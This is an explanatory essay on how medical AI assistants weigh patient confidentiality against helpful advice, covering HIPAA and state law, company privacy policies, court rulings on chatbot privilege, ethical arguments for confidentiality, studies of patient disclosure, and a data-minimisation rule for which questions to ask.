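# Patient Confidentiality and Helpfulness in Medical AI Assistants

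## What confidentiality means when the listener is software

Medical AI assistants are programs built on large language models that answer health questions, explain test results, read medical records and deal with clinics or insurers for patients. Hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT for health advice each week, CBS News reported in *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026). Microsoft's consumer products answer more than 50 million health questions a day, according to *Introducing Copilot Health* (Gross, Hames and colleagues, 2026). An assistant gives better answers when it knows more about the person asking, but anything it learns can later reach someone who uses it against that person. Doctors have dealt with this conflict for centuries, under rules written for human listeners who can lose their licence if they break them.

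A woman who is eight weeks pregnant and takes lithium for bipolar disorder asks an assistant whether she can take ibuprofen for a headache. Most healthy adults can take it at the dose on the packet, but she probably should not. Ibuprofen slows the kidneys' clearance of lithium, and a toxic dose of lithium is not much higher than an effective one, so a few days of ibuprofen can push her blood level into the toxic range. Her pregnancy is another reason for caution. US labelling warns against ibuprofen from about the twentieth week, and clinicians usually suggest acetaminophen (paracetamol) before then too.

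A safe answer therefore depends on her psychiatric diagnosis and her pregnancy, which may be the two facts she least wants known. The diagnosis can count against her with an employer or in a custody dispute, and in some US states a pregnancy that ends early can draw the attention of the authorities.

### Confidentiality and helpfulness

Confidentiality is the duty of someone who receives information in a relationship of trust not to share it without permission or sufficient reason. A psychiatrist takes on this duty by listening to a patient. Privacy is broader and concerns who gets to learn about the patient in the first place. A stranger who reads the label on her pill bottle through a window invades her privacy but doesn't breach confidentiality. Data security means the technical and organisational measures that keep intruders out, such as encryption and access controls. Even with flawless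 security, a hospital breaches confidentiality if a nurse tells the patient's sister that the patient takes lithium. Privilege is a legal rule that keeps certain confidential communications out of court evidence. Much confidential information is not privileged. For example, a bank must not tell a customer's neighbours what is in her account, but it must answer a subpoena.

A language model cannot owe anyone a legal duty, so the definition of confidentiality fits it badly. The duties fall on the developer that trains the model and usually runs it, the organisation that offers it to patients, and any clinician involved. When people say that an assistant keeps a confidence, they can only mean that it behaves as those parties' duties or promises require.

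Helpfulness here means advice that is correct for this patient and that she can use. Ibuprofen is safe for most people, but telling her so would be wrong advice in her case. "Ask your doctor" is sound advice, but it is little use to her at two in the morning. In *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health* (Benton, 2026), Jordan Dale, the chief health AI officer at Houston Methodist Hospital, says that AI answers go wrong when patients leave out context, which a patient with something to hide will do.

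An assistant can fail a patient by leaking information to a recipient who should not have it, or by wrongfully withholding information, which means failing to use or pass on what her care, or a request she has authorised, requires. For example, if the assistant ignores the medication list in a connected record to be discreet, it hasn't leaked anything, but she may still end up in hospital.

### Four places she might ask

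She might type the question into a consumer chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Copilot. The company that built the model also deploys it, and the company and its contractors receive her data. The company's duties come from its own terms, consumer protection law and state laws on health data. No clinician takes part, so no professional duty of confidentiality arises.

She might instead ask an assistant in her hospital's patient portal. The hospital receives the question and may file it in her chart, where nurses and doctors can read it under the professional duties they already owe her. The hospital is also responsible for the data under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. The developer handles the data as the hospital's vendor under a Business Associate Agreement, a contract that brings HIPAA duties with it. The developer's public privacy policy may not apply here. OpenAI's *Privacy Policy*,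 for example, excludes content that the company processes for business customers, because the customer agreements cover it.

Her obstetrician might put the question to an AI assistant built for clinicians without her knowing. The obstetrician's duty to her is unchanged, and a vendor under the right agreement may process her details. But a doctor who pastes her notes into an ordinary consumer chatbot has disclosed them to a company that has made no such agreement. OpenAI sells ChatGPT for Healthcare and ChatGPT for Clinicians for clinical work. Anthropic has a clinical version of Claude, which Neowin's *Claude can now read your health data and give you personalized insights* described as HIPAA-compliant.

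Finally, she might use an agent, an assistant that acts for her by logging in to the portal, writing to the pharmacy or disputing a bill with the insurer. Her data then goes to the developer and to everyone the agent writes to. The pharmacy and the insurer have HIPAA duties for what they receive. The developer has much the same duties as it would for a consumer chatbot, though an agent can do much more damage. The agent has no legal standing of its own. Pope's *Confidentiality and HIPAA* explains that the "personal representatives" whom HIPAA treats like the patient are guardians, health care proxies, and family members or friends with authority under state law. All of them are people. The agent has only whatever authority she has given it.

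### What HIPAA covers and where it stops

HIPAA binds health care providers, health plans and clearinghouses (firms that process claims data) that transmit health information electronically, along with the business associates that handle it for them. The identifiable health information they hold is called protected health information, or PHI. Pope explains that clinicians may share what they need to treat the patient. For many other purposes, they may use or share only the minimum the purpose requires, a rule known as the minimum necessary standard. Sharing PHI with a life insurer or a marketing firm requires the patient's signed authorisation.

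HIPAA protection depends on who holds the data. The patient's medication list is PHI in her clinic's computer. She has a right to a copy, and the 21st Century Cures Act, a federal law, makes that right practical by requiring clinics to maintain standard interfaces through which patients can move their records and by penalising clinics that obstruct access. If she sends the list to a consumer chatbot, the clinic's copy is still PHI, but the chatbot's identical copy largely falls outside HIPAA, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The New(ish) Architecture of Consumer Health and Artificial Intelligence* explains. The chatbot's developer is not a provider or a health plan, and because it works for her, it is not a business associate either. Microsoft's health executive Dominic King took a similar view when the company launched Copilot Health, saying that a consumer product working with the user's own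 data did not need HIPAA, as The Next Web reported in *Microsoft launches Copilot Health*.

Sara Geoghegan of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, correctly notes in EPIC's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* (2026) that the company behind ChatGPT can change its terms at any time, but she overstates in concluding that only the company's own disclosures and promises bind ChatGPT. The Future of Privacy Forum lists many other legal protections. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, including breaking a published privacy promise, and it enforces a separate rule on notifying people of health data breaches. California's medical confidentiality law goes further than HIPAA in places, Illinois restricts AI in mental health care, and Washington's My Health My Data Act covers consumer health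 data whoever holds it. Washington residents can sue under their act, whereas HIPAA gives patients no right to a private lawsuit. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation also applies whoever holds the data, so Europe does not have the same gap in coverage as the United States.

The patient's protection is no longer uniform and depends on the state she lives in and on what the company has promised. Members of Congress have proposed a national ban on selling health and location data that people enter into AI systems (Ofonagoro, 2026, *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data*).

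### What the companies promise

OpenAI announced its current health product in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) and began rolling it out to US users on July 23, 2026. Users can connect Apple Health and their medical records, then ask about them anywhere in ChatGPT. In its help page *Health in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that, whatever the user's general training setting, it will not train its foundation models on connected records or on conversations that use them. It also promises not to use them to target advertising. It offers no Business Associate Agreement for this product.

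That promise applies to connected data. If the patient links her records and asks about ibuprofen, it covers the conversation. If she connects nothing and types that she is pregnant and on lithium, her ordinary ChatGPT settings apply to those same two facts, and OpenAI may train on them if those settings allow it. Few people would guess that keeping their records out as a precaution can leave them with a weaker promise.

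OpenAI does not create memories directly from synced records, but if memory is on, a conversation that uses those records can create memories for later chats. When a user disconnects a source, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but anything that has already appeared in the user's chat history stays until they delete the chats.

OpenAI's more formal *Health Privacy Notice*, dated June 29, 2026, is less protective than the help page. In it, OpenAI says that it does not use this data to improve its foundation models "by default", a qualifier missing from the help page. It also allows a limited number of staff and service providers to access the data to improve model safety, unless the user has opted out. OpenAI does not sell the data, but it reserves the right to disclose it to meet legal obligations and to protect the safety of users or the public.

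According to Gross and colleagues, Microsoft keeps Copilot Health conversations separate from the rest of Copilot and does not train on them. Anthropic requires users to opt in before Claude can read a health app, and Neowin reported that the company does not use those conversations for training or chat memory. Neowin also noted that Anthropic had not specified whether it processes the data for purposes such as abuse prevention, but under its *Consumer Health Data Privacy Policy*, the company uses the data to investigate abuse and crime, to meet legal obligations and, in aggregated form, to improve its services. All three companies promise to limit training on health conversations, but none promises that no human will read them.

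### Reviewers and courts

How many ChatGPT conversations people review is in dispute. In September 2026 two users filed a proposed class action alleging that workers at outside companies review millions of them without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. That figure may prove wrong. OpenAI's argument in another privacy suit is more telling, because the company said the plaintiff had consented to terms under which it may disclose her prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). This may well be a good defence in contract law, but few patients would stay with a psychiatrist who made the same argument to them.

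Conversations can also be exposed through the courts. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) summarised a Washington Post review that found chatbot conversations cited in 12 public court cases over two years. This is probably an undercount, since much evidence never becomes public. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to authorities in the second half of 2025, more than four times as many as in the same period a year earlier. With hundreds of millions of users, the risk to any one person is very small, but it is larger for someone in a lawsuit. In one of the cases, a teenager had sued social media companies over harm to his mental health, and the defence lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history. The pregnant patient could face the same request in a custody dispute.

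Lawsuits can also expose the chats of users who have nothing to do with them. *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (Axios, 2026) reports that news organisations suing OpenAI over copyright gained access to millions of ChatGPT logs, including temporary chats that should have disappeared after 30 days. Nor can the company always prevent chats from being published. *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (Owen, December 5, 2026) reports that a California judge ordered a mass shooter's chats made public over OpenAI's objection.

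The leading decision on whether chats with an AI are privileged concerns legal advice, but some of its reasoning bears on whether a patient could claim privilege. In February 2026, Judge Rakoff held in *United States v. Heppner* that a fraud defendant's chats with Claude were not privileged. Two of his several reasons are relevant to medicine. He found that recognised privileges require "a trusting human relationship" with someone like a licensed professional, which cannot exist with Claude. He also found that the defendant could not reasonably have expected confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect chats, train on them and disclose them to third parties.

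*AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner* (Curl and Kshirsagar, 2026) accepts the result but rejects the argument from the privacy policy, since cloud storage and email providers have similar terms and lawyers do not lose privilege by using them. This objection makes little difference for a consumer chatbot, because the lack of a human professional is enough to defeat the claim. It matters much more for an assistant provided by a hospital or used by a clinician, because doctors and patients have a protected relationship in many states. The objection is the better argument, because if a vendor's terms could destroy confidentiality, a doctor might forfeit the patient's privilege by dictating a note.

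Other courts have sided with users. On the day Rakoff ruled from the bench, a Michigan magistrate judge protected a self-represented litigant's exchanges with ChatGPT as work product, meaning material prepared for litigation. A Texas court later held that privilege covered consultations with ChatGPT in a commercial dispute, according to Gil (2026) in the Israeli newspaper *Globes*. Both rulings concern the use of ChatGPT in legal disputes, and neither gives patients a medical privilege.

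A hospital patient starts from a stronger legal position than a chatbot user. In the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Coe v. Blanche* (2026), patients trying to stop NYU from giving their information to the US Justice Department could invoke New York's physician–patient privilege. A chatbot user would struggle to do the same if the department wanted their logs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called for a new privilege to cover sensitive health and legal conversations with AI.

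### Contextual integrity

The law assigns duties according to who holds the data or where the patient lives. These rules don't fully explain why it feels wrong for a patient's employer to learn that she takes lithium, but right for her obstetrician to know. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed the theory of contextual integrity, from 2004 onwards, to answer such questions. On her account, information can be passed on without violating privacy if it flows according to the norms of the setting in which it was shared. She describes a flow by five features: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the conditions under which it is passed on. Changing any one of them can turn a proper flow into a violation.

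| | She tells her obstetrician | She types it into a consumer chatbot | Her agent includes it in an email to her manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The patient | The patient | The agent, from her account |
| Recipient | The obstetrician | The developer and its contractors | Her employer |
| Subject | The patient | The patient | The patient |
| Type of information | Lithium use, pregnancy | Lithium use, pregnancy | Lithium use, pregnancy |
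| Conditions of transmission | In confidence, for her treatment | Terms of service that the developer can revise | None that she agreed to |

Medicine has long-settled norms for the first flow, and almost anyone would call the last one a violation. The chatbot column is harder because people have not settled what a developer owes someone who confides in its chatbot. Critics of the theory object that an account of privacy built on existing norms has little to offer where norms are missing or bad. Nissenbaum answers that a new flow should be judged by whether it serves the purposes of the setting. Health care exists to get people well, and for that they must be willing to speak. By this test, the chatbot may learn about the lithium to answer a question about ibuprofen, but the developer may not sell that fact to advertisers. The theory does not settle whether a contractor may read the chat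 to improve safety.

The record of a patient with bipolar disorder may mention that her mother had it too. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that medical records often describe relatives who never agreed to share anything with an AI platform, while consent procedures usually assume that the data concerns one person.

### Four decisions

The assistant must decide what to ask. It can answer the ibuprofen question in general terms, or first ask what other medicines she takes and whether she might be pregnant. If it has access to her record, it must also decide what to look up. The medication list would be enough, but an agent may also open the psychiatric notes and never mention them in its answer. Fetching identifying data without showing it is called silent access, and a patient who sees only the answer cannot notice it.

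An assistant that can send messages must decide who should receive a patient's information, since her pharmacist has a use for facts that her manager does not. It must also decide whether to warn anyone if she writes something that suggests danger to herself or someone else. Therapists in many US states have a duty to protect people their patients threaten. For an assistant, the nearest equivalent is escalation, which means passing the conversation to a human reviewer, a contact she has chosen or an authority.

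## The arguments for medical confidentiality and how far they reach

Writers on medical ethics give three main reasons for doctors to keep patients' secrets. Doctors have in effect promised to do so, patients have a right to control who knows about their lives, and patients who trust their doctors get better care. These reasons lead to the same conclusion in ordinary practice, but they lead to different conclusions when a patient is dangerous or when the listener is a chatbot.

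### Promise, control and trust

The argument from promise is that a psychiatrist who asks a patient about her moods in order to treat her implicitly promises to keep her answers private, because both know that psychiatrists keep such things to themselves. The patient relies on that promise when she answers. Breaking a promise that someone has relied on wrongs that person unless there is a weightier reason to break it. A psychiatrist who, without such a reason, tells the patient's sister about the patient's lithium prescription therefore wrongs the patient, even if she never finds out and no harm follows.

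A promise of confidentiality binds physicians only to what it covers, though, and that has long been vague. The Hippocratic oath told physicians to keep to themselves whatever they must not "spread abroad" but, as *The end of medical confidentiality?* points out, left each physician to judge what that included.

The argument from control is that a competent adult has the right to run her own life. This includes deciding who knows about her diagnosis, because that knowledge affects how her employer, her family and a custody judge treat her. Other people therefore need her permission to pass the diagnosis on. *Bioethics for clinicians* takes the limit of this right from John Stuart Mill, who held that society may restrict a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others. On that view, her control weakens when her secret endangers someone else, but not merely because she would be better off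 if more people knew.

The argument from trust concerns consequences, and it has four steps:

1. Patients who expect a doctor to keep their secrets seek care more readily and tell the doctor more.
2. Doctors who know more give better care.
3. When doctors break confidences, patients come to expect less secrecy, including from other doctors.
4. The care lost in this way outweighs the good that routine breaches do.

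This argument starts with the claim that patients may avoid seeking help or under-report their symptoms if they think doctors will disclose what they say. The General Medical Council, which regulates UK doctors, makes this claim in *Confidentiality*. Unlike the argument from promise, this argument gives little reason to object to a breach that nobody ever discovers. It also depends on facts about how patients behave, which researchers can check.

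### Whether to allow exceptions

In *Medical confidentiality* (1986), Michael Kottow argued that confidentiality should have no exceptions. He claimed that any exception makes patients suspicious and doctors untrustworthy, and that a doctor who breaks a confidence to serve some higher value makes the patient's protection depend on that doctor's morals. He added that society already accepts similar dangers when it lets priests, lawyers and bankers keep secrets. That comparison is weak, because banks answer subpoenas and most American lawyers may reveal a client's confidence to prevent a death.

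The main professional codes all allow exceptions. Under the American Medical Association (AMA) code, doctors may share information without specific consent when colleagues need it for the patient's care or for health care operations, or when the law requires them to give it to the authorities. If there is a reasonable probability that the patient will seriously harm themself or an identifiable person, doctors may also alert someone who can reduce the threat.

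The British guidance gives more weight to the patient's refusal. The General Medical Council's *Disclosures for the protection of patients and others* allows doctors to disclose information in the public interest when silence could expose other people to death or serious harm. If only the patient is at risk, doctors should usually respect a competent adult's refusal, even if the patient could die. The World Medical Association's *International Code of Medical Ethics* (1949, last revised in 2022) allows disclosure without consent only in exceptional cases, when an overriding ethical obligation requires it and every other solution has failed. All three bodies tell doctors to disclose as little as possible.

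Defenders of the qualified view have a good answer to Kottow. The General Medical Council requires doctors who are considering a breach to weigh the damage it would do to public trust in the profession. A doctor can therefore agree with everything Kottow says about trust and still decide that a life outweighs it. A defender of the absolute view could reply that doctors will weigh the two badly, because the threatened person is vivid to them, while the damage to trust is spread over thousands of future patients they will never meet.

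The philosopher Kenneth Kipnis (2003), in *In Defense of Absolute Confidentiality*, grants that doctors must help to prevent serious harm but argues that reporting dangerous patients defeats this purpose. Doctors who intend to report must tell patients in advance, since otherwise their assurances of confidentiality are fraudulent. Some dangerous patients won't mind being reported, so the doctor can ask their permission. Those who do mind will keep quiet once they know the rule, leaving the doctor with nothing to report and no chance to persuade them to give up a weapon, take medication or enter hospital.

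Kipnis leaves out the patients who would refuse permission but talk anyway, because they are distressed, have forgotten the warning or partly want someone to stop them. A reporting rule can protect the people these patients threaten. *A challenge to unqualified medical confidentiality* (2018), a reply to Kipnis, concludes that a qualified policy is the more rational choice as things stand.

Which side is right depends on how often patients confide and how often doctors then prevent violence, and both are hard to measure. Suppose 60 of every 100 dangerous patients would confide in a doctor who never reports, and the doctor would persuade a third of them, or 20, not to commit violence. Suppose only 40 would confide in a doctor who does report, but reporting and persuasion together would prevent violence in 60% of those cases, or 24. On these invented figures, the reporting rule does slightly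 better. If only 30 would confide in the doctor who reports, that rule prevents violence in 18 cases, and the absolute rule Kipnis defends does better. An absolute rule protects more people only when it raises disclosure by a larger factor than reporting raises the rate of prevention.

### Siegler's objection

Both sides assume that medical confidentiality still exists. In 1982 the physician and ethicist Mark Siegler called it a "decrepit concept" because hospitals had already done away with it. *The "Decrepit Concept" of Confidentiality, 30 Years Later* (Anesi, 2012) retells his example of a man who came in for a routine gallbladder operation. Between 15 and 100 staff and students had a legitimate reason to look at his record. None of them had gossiped, but he felt that the hospital had breached his confidentiality. The General Medical Council's guidance partly supports the patient's view,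 since it counts sharing information within a care team as disclosure.

Siegler wanted hospitals to limit access to patient records to staff who needed it, divide the records into sections and let patients veto who saw what. Anesi accepts the first proposal but rejects the others, because a surgeon may need to know about a psychiatric drug and a patient is badly placed to judge which consultants should see that information. In Anesi's view, sharing records more widely is still in the spirit of confidentiality as long as everyone who sees them has a part in the patient's care.

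Siegler's objection weakens the argument from promise most. A patient who assumes that only one person will hear what they say thinks the hospital has promised more than it has, and the remedy is to explain who will read the chart. The argument from trust can still hold if a hundred people read the chart, provided that none of them tells the patient's employer.

### Do patients hold back?

Much of the evidence on trust concerns teenagers who want to keep something from their parents. In *Confidentiality in health care* (1993), a survey of 1,295 Massachusetts high school students, a quarter said they would forgo care in some situations to keep their parents from finding out.

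In a randomised trial, *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (1997), Ford and colleagues played a recording of a doctor's appointment to 562 students at three suburban high schools in California. Depending on the version, the doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised it with exceptions or did not mention it. A promise of either sort raised the share of students willing to talk about sexuality, drugs or mental health from 39% to 46.5%, and the share willing to seek care in future from 53% to 67%.

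Of the students who heard an unconditional promise, 72% would have gone back to that doctor, compared with 62% of those who heard a promise with exceptions, a gap Kipnis would expect. But compared with saying nothing about confidentiality, the conditional promise still achieved about half the gain of the unconditional one. More than half of the students would have kept sensitive matters to themselves even after a promise, so fear of exposure is only part of what keeps people quiet.

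In *Effect of mandatory parental notification on adolescent girls' use of sexual health* (2002), Reddy and colleagues asked 950 girls under 18 at all 33 Planned Parenthood family planning clinics in Wisconsin what they would do if the law required clinics to tell parents about requests for prescribed contraceptives. In response, 59% said they would stop using the clinics' sexual health services, drop some of them, or delay testing or treatment for sexually transmitted diseases. Although the survey made clear that parents would hear only about contraceptives, 11% said they would give up or delay tests or treatment for disease. This is good evidence that breaching confidentiality about one kind of care makes people wary of seeking other kinds.

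A later survey of 1,526 girls at publicly funded clinics in 33 states had a milder result. Most said they would keep using the clinic or switch to over-the-counter contraceptives such as condoms, MDedge reported.

These are all stated intentions, and teenagers may not do what they say. *Confidential Reproductive Health Services for Minors* (Jones and Boonstra, 2004) describes two places where the rules changed. In October 1992, Connecticut stopped requiring parental consent for minors' HIV tests. Over the next year, the number of tests among adolescents rose by 104%, while testing fell among 18- to 22-year-olds, whom the change did not affect. In 1998, the only public health clinic in McHenry County, Illinois, began requiring parental consent for prescription contraceptives. Over the next two years, the proportion of births to women under 19 rose in the county and fell in similar counties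 nearby.

The Connecticut result is the best evidence here that secrecy changes behaviour, because it measures what people did and includes a comparison group. It probably overstates the effect, since the new law removed the need for a parent's permission as well as the risk of a parent finding out. The McHenry evidence comes from only one county.

A promise of confidentiality can't build trust among people who don't believe it. Jones and Boonstra also describe a small study in which students read a statement of conditional confidentiality, and 62% still believed afterwards that a doctor would tell their parents about a sexually transmitted disease.

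Together, these studies support the first and third steps of the argument from trust in the case of teenagers who hide things from their parents. But parents have unusual power over a patient, and an adult may care much less that a stranger at a contractor's office could read her chat.

### Telling a computer

Patients also hold back information because they fear what the doctor will think of them. Confidentiality doesn't ease that fear, but talking to a machine instead might.

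Gratch, Lucas and colleagues tested this in *It's Only a Computer* (2014) with an animated interviewer that asked people about their mental health. They told some participants that a computer controlled the interviewer and others that a person in another room was watching and choosing its replies. Separately, they varied whether a person really was in control. People who believed they were talking to a computer reported being less afraid to disclose things about themselves and trying less hard to make a good impression. Whether a person really was in control affected only how easy people found the system to use.

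The researchers recruited 239 people but analysed only 154, partly because they excluded participants who had not believed what they were told. The effect may therefore be smaller among ordinary users. The result also depended on participants thinking that nobody was watching, so a user who learns that staff or contractors may read her chats no longer has that reason to be more open with a machine.

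Some recent work also finds that people are more open with software. In *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), a field study of AI health coaching, users of an AI diary said they shared things with it that they would not normally tell other people, including a relative's death. Several attributed this to the lack of judgement. The finding relies on self-reports from people who already used the diary.

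Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, found the opposite. They asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with a question about seeing or hearing things that others don't. The script was always the same, but willingness to disclose averaged 4.78 with a doctor in the room, 4.23 with a doctor on a screen and 3.85 with a chatbot.

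Alsaad and colleagues go further than their data when they conclude that people are less willing to confide in chatbots than in humans. The difference between the chatbot and the online doctor was not statistically significant. Participants who saw the online doctor also tended to agree, at 5.12 on a seven-point scale, that they had been chatting with a machine, so the comparison barely separated the two. The experiment does show that people would rather confide in a doctor in person.

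Beets, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for health*, surveyed a representative sample of 1,388 Dutch adults about imagined chatbot conversations. Willingness to disclose averaged 2.61 out of 5 and did not differ significantly between sensitive and other conditions. It rose by 0.46 of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of perceived benefit and fell by only 0.18 for each of perceived risk. The survey did not compare chatbots with human listeners, and the links with benefit and risk are correlations. Still, the results suggest that people who expect a useful answer will give a chatbot sensitive facts even when they see the risks.

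Anonymity may explain part of the disagreement between these studies. In *Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)*, people were more comfortable giving a chatbot sensitive health information than details that identified them. Gratch and colleagues told participants that the system preserved their anonymity. A chatbot with the user's name, payment details and medical records offers much less anonymity.

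### When the listener is a company's model

The argument from control applies almost unchanged to AI assistants, because it depends on how disclosure could affect the patient's life, not on whom she tells. A patient who could lose her job if her employer learned that she takes lithium has the same claim to decide who learns it from a chatbot company as from a psychiatrist. But her permission means little if she doesn't understand her data settings.

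The argument from promise still applies to AI models, but less strongly. A model has sworn no oath and has no licence to lose. Patients can rely on the company's published promises, though these are more limited than a doctor's.

Whether a company also makes an implied promise is a harder question. *Confidentiality, public interest, and the human right to science* explains that English courts have long found a duty of confidence, stated or implied, in relationships of trust as well as in contracts. In those courts, a company's lack of a medical licence does not settle whether it owes this duty. A company that invites people to upload their medical records and discuss them in private seems to be asking them to confide in it, regardless of its terms.

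Doctors also have duties that chatbot companies do not clearly share. The World Medical Association tells doctors who report to a third party about a patient's care to say so at the outset and get the patient's consent, and it forbids them to let commercial interests affect their judgement. A chatbot company has its own commercial interests in what the patient tells it, and a long privacy notice is a poor substitute for disclosing this at the start of the conversation.

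The argument from trust is the least certain to apply to chatbots. Chatbots do give worse advice when users withhold information, as the ibuprofen question shows, but the evidence is mixed on whether users withhold it when they doubt it will stay private. If users keep confiding in chatbots whatever the companies do, the argument gives the companies little reason to prevent leaks. Those users would be more exposed than patients who hold back, and the case for protecting them would have to rest mainly on their right to control their own information.

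### Creating the duty by law

Legislators could impose the missing duty, for example by treating AI companies as information fiduciaries. A fiduciary is legally required to act loyally in another person's interests, as trustees and doctors must. The law professor Daniel Solove argues on the website of his training company, TeachPrivacy, that this change is long overdue for AI in health care. He agrees with Nita Farahany of Duke Law that ChatGPT does not owe its users the fiduciary duty that doctors owe their patients. Solove traces the idea of information fiduciaries to the legal scholar Ian Kerr in 2001 and to his own work in 2004.

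A company with fiduciary duties to its users would have to keep their information confidential, avoid using it against their interests and disclose its conflicts of interest. Outsiders who induce a breach of confidence could also be liable. Solove cites a 1965 case in which a court held an insurer liable for inducing a doctor to break a patient's confidence, and the same principle could apply to a data broker that buys health chats.

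The proposal suits chatbots because it puts the duty on the company, which can be sued, and does not depend on anyone having a medical licence. But it is vague. Like contextual integrity, a duty of loyalty plainly rules out selling the lithium patient's chats to advertisers. It does not settle whether a contractor may read them to improve safety, since that might benefit her and certainly benefits the company. The company also has shareholders, whose interests will often conflict with hers. For-profit hospitals face the same conflict, so it is not a decisive objection, but a statute would need to list the forbidden uses of data.

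The other proposal is Sam Altman's privilege for conversations with AI, which he has defended by comparing them to talks with a therapist. Ryan Calo, co-director of the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, replied that therapists are also obliged to warn when they know that someone will get hurt (Tech Policy Lab, *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?*, 2026). His reply is fair, and a company that wants a therapist's protection can expect lawmakers to ask which of a therapist's duties it will accept.

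A legal privilege would keep the pregnant patient's chats out of a custody case, but it would not stop the company from training on them, showing them to contractors or changing its terms. It would also keep evidence from the courts, possibly including evidence against the company, so the right to waive it should belong to the user. Its scope is hard to define because people ask about their health, their divorce and their tax return in the same chat.

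Fiduciary duties are a better place to start than a privilege, because they cover what the company does with every user's data, while a privilege helps only the few users who end up in litigation. The argument from consequences for a privilege is also weaker here than in therapy, because nobody has shown that fear of a subpoena keeps many people from telling a chatbot about their health.

If the argument from trust holds for chatbots, even in part, then confidentiality is partly a means to helpfulness, and the two conflict less than they seem to. The patient will mention her lithium only if she thinks it will stay private, and if she doesn't mention it, the assistant may tell her that ibuprofen is safe.

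## What an assistant should ask a patient to reveal

A person who asks about ibuprofen seldom lists all her medications unprompted, so the safety of the advice she gets often depends on what the assistant asks. It may give advice that is wrong for her if it asks too little, but unnecessary questions leave a company holding facts about her that did nothing to help her.

### Data minimisation also forbids asking too little

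European law addresses this problem through data minimisation. Article 5(1)(c) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for a stated purpose. UK law has the same wording. According to guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, data are adequate if they are sufficient to fulfil the purpose properly, relevant if they have a rational link to it, and limited to what is necessary if the organisation holds no more than it needs for that purpose.

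This principle also sets a minimum, because the data must be "adequate", though people usually cite it as a reason to collect less. The ICO warns that data may be inadequate when an organisation makes decisions about someone with an incomplete understanding of the facts. An assistant that tells the pregnant patient on lithium that ibuprofen is safe, without asking her anything, seems to fit that description.

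In one of the ICO's examples, a recruitment agency collects too much information by asking every applicant about health conditions that matter only for certain manual jobs. In another, an employer may record the blood groups of staff who do hazardous work because an accident is foreseeable, even if none ever happens. By the same reasoning, an assistant may ask whether a patient takes drugs that interact with ibuprofen, even though most people take none. But it may not collect the patient's psychiatric history just in case it becomes useful later.

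The questions an assistant can justify asking a patient depend largely on how the company describes its purpose. A company that says its purpose is "supporting your health" could defend almost any question, while one that says it is answering the patient's question could defend only a few. The narrower description is better here because the ICO considers it particularly important to keep sensitive categories of data, including health data, to a minimum.

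### When a question is worth asking

The legal principle can become a rule for individual questions. The assistant should ask for a fact only if at least one possible answer would change its advice and the expected benefit of better advice outweighs the loss of privacy from answering.

Suppose that 2% of people who ask about ibuprofen take a drug that interacts dangerously with it, and that wrongly telling one of them it is safe does 100 units of harm. (These figures are invented.) Asking about interacting drugs then prevents an average of 0.02 × 100 = 2 units of harm per person asked. Asking where they work would prevent none, because the advice about ibuprofen would be the same, so even a tiny loss of privacy is enough to rule that question out.

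The privacy risk falls mostly on people who have something to reveal. If naming the drug does such a person 10 units of harm on average, because an employer or a court might learn of it, the expected harm is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 units per person asked. The 2% appears in both calculations, so the drug's rarity makes little difference to the comparison. The result depends mainly on whether someone who takes the drug gains more from the warning than she risks by mentioning it.

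The value of a question also depends on what the assistant would have advised without asking, so a safe default can make some questions unnecessary. The assistant could recommend acetaminophen to everyone, which would protect the lithium patient. If that were slightly worse for the other 98%, by 1 unit each, the policy would lose an average of 0.98 units per person, and asking about interacting drugs would be worth 0.98 units instead of 2.

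*A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks the patient only for facts that would help it choose between possible answers. The system uses a database linking symptoms to diagnoses to list the diagnoses that fit what the patient has said, then asks about the fact that best separates them. It repeats this until the answers support a conclusion or it has to stop without one, then passes everything to an ordinary language model.

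The researchers tested the system on 1,034 synthetic patient records after hiding about half of the symptoms in each. With the extra questions, five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, ranked the exact diagnosis first in 57.7% to 71.1% of cases. Without the questions, they did so in 0.6% to 11.0% of cases, even when they first rephrased the patient's query.

These gains probably overstate what real patients would see, because a simulated patient answered every question from the hidden record, and a real patient with a secret might not. The comparison was also weak, since answering "viral sinusitis" every time would have scored 29%. When the models only had to name the broad category of illness, they were right in 74.7% to 83.8% of cases without asking any questions, and asking questions raised this to about 90%. A patient who only wants to know roughly what kind of problem she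 has can therefore reveal much less. The system chooses questions by how informative they are, so a developer would still need to add a penalty for intruding on privacy.

### Current assistants still ask too little

Context-seeking is one of the seven themes in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how models handle realistic health conversations. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, describes the theme as identifying when key information is missing and seeking the most informative context.

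The best models now score higher than doctors on a successor, HealthBench Professional. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reported a score of 59.0 for GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians, compared with 43.7 for physicians who had unlimited time and internet access. But these are overall scores, so a model can do well on them and still ask too few questions.

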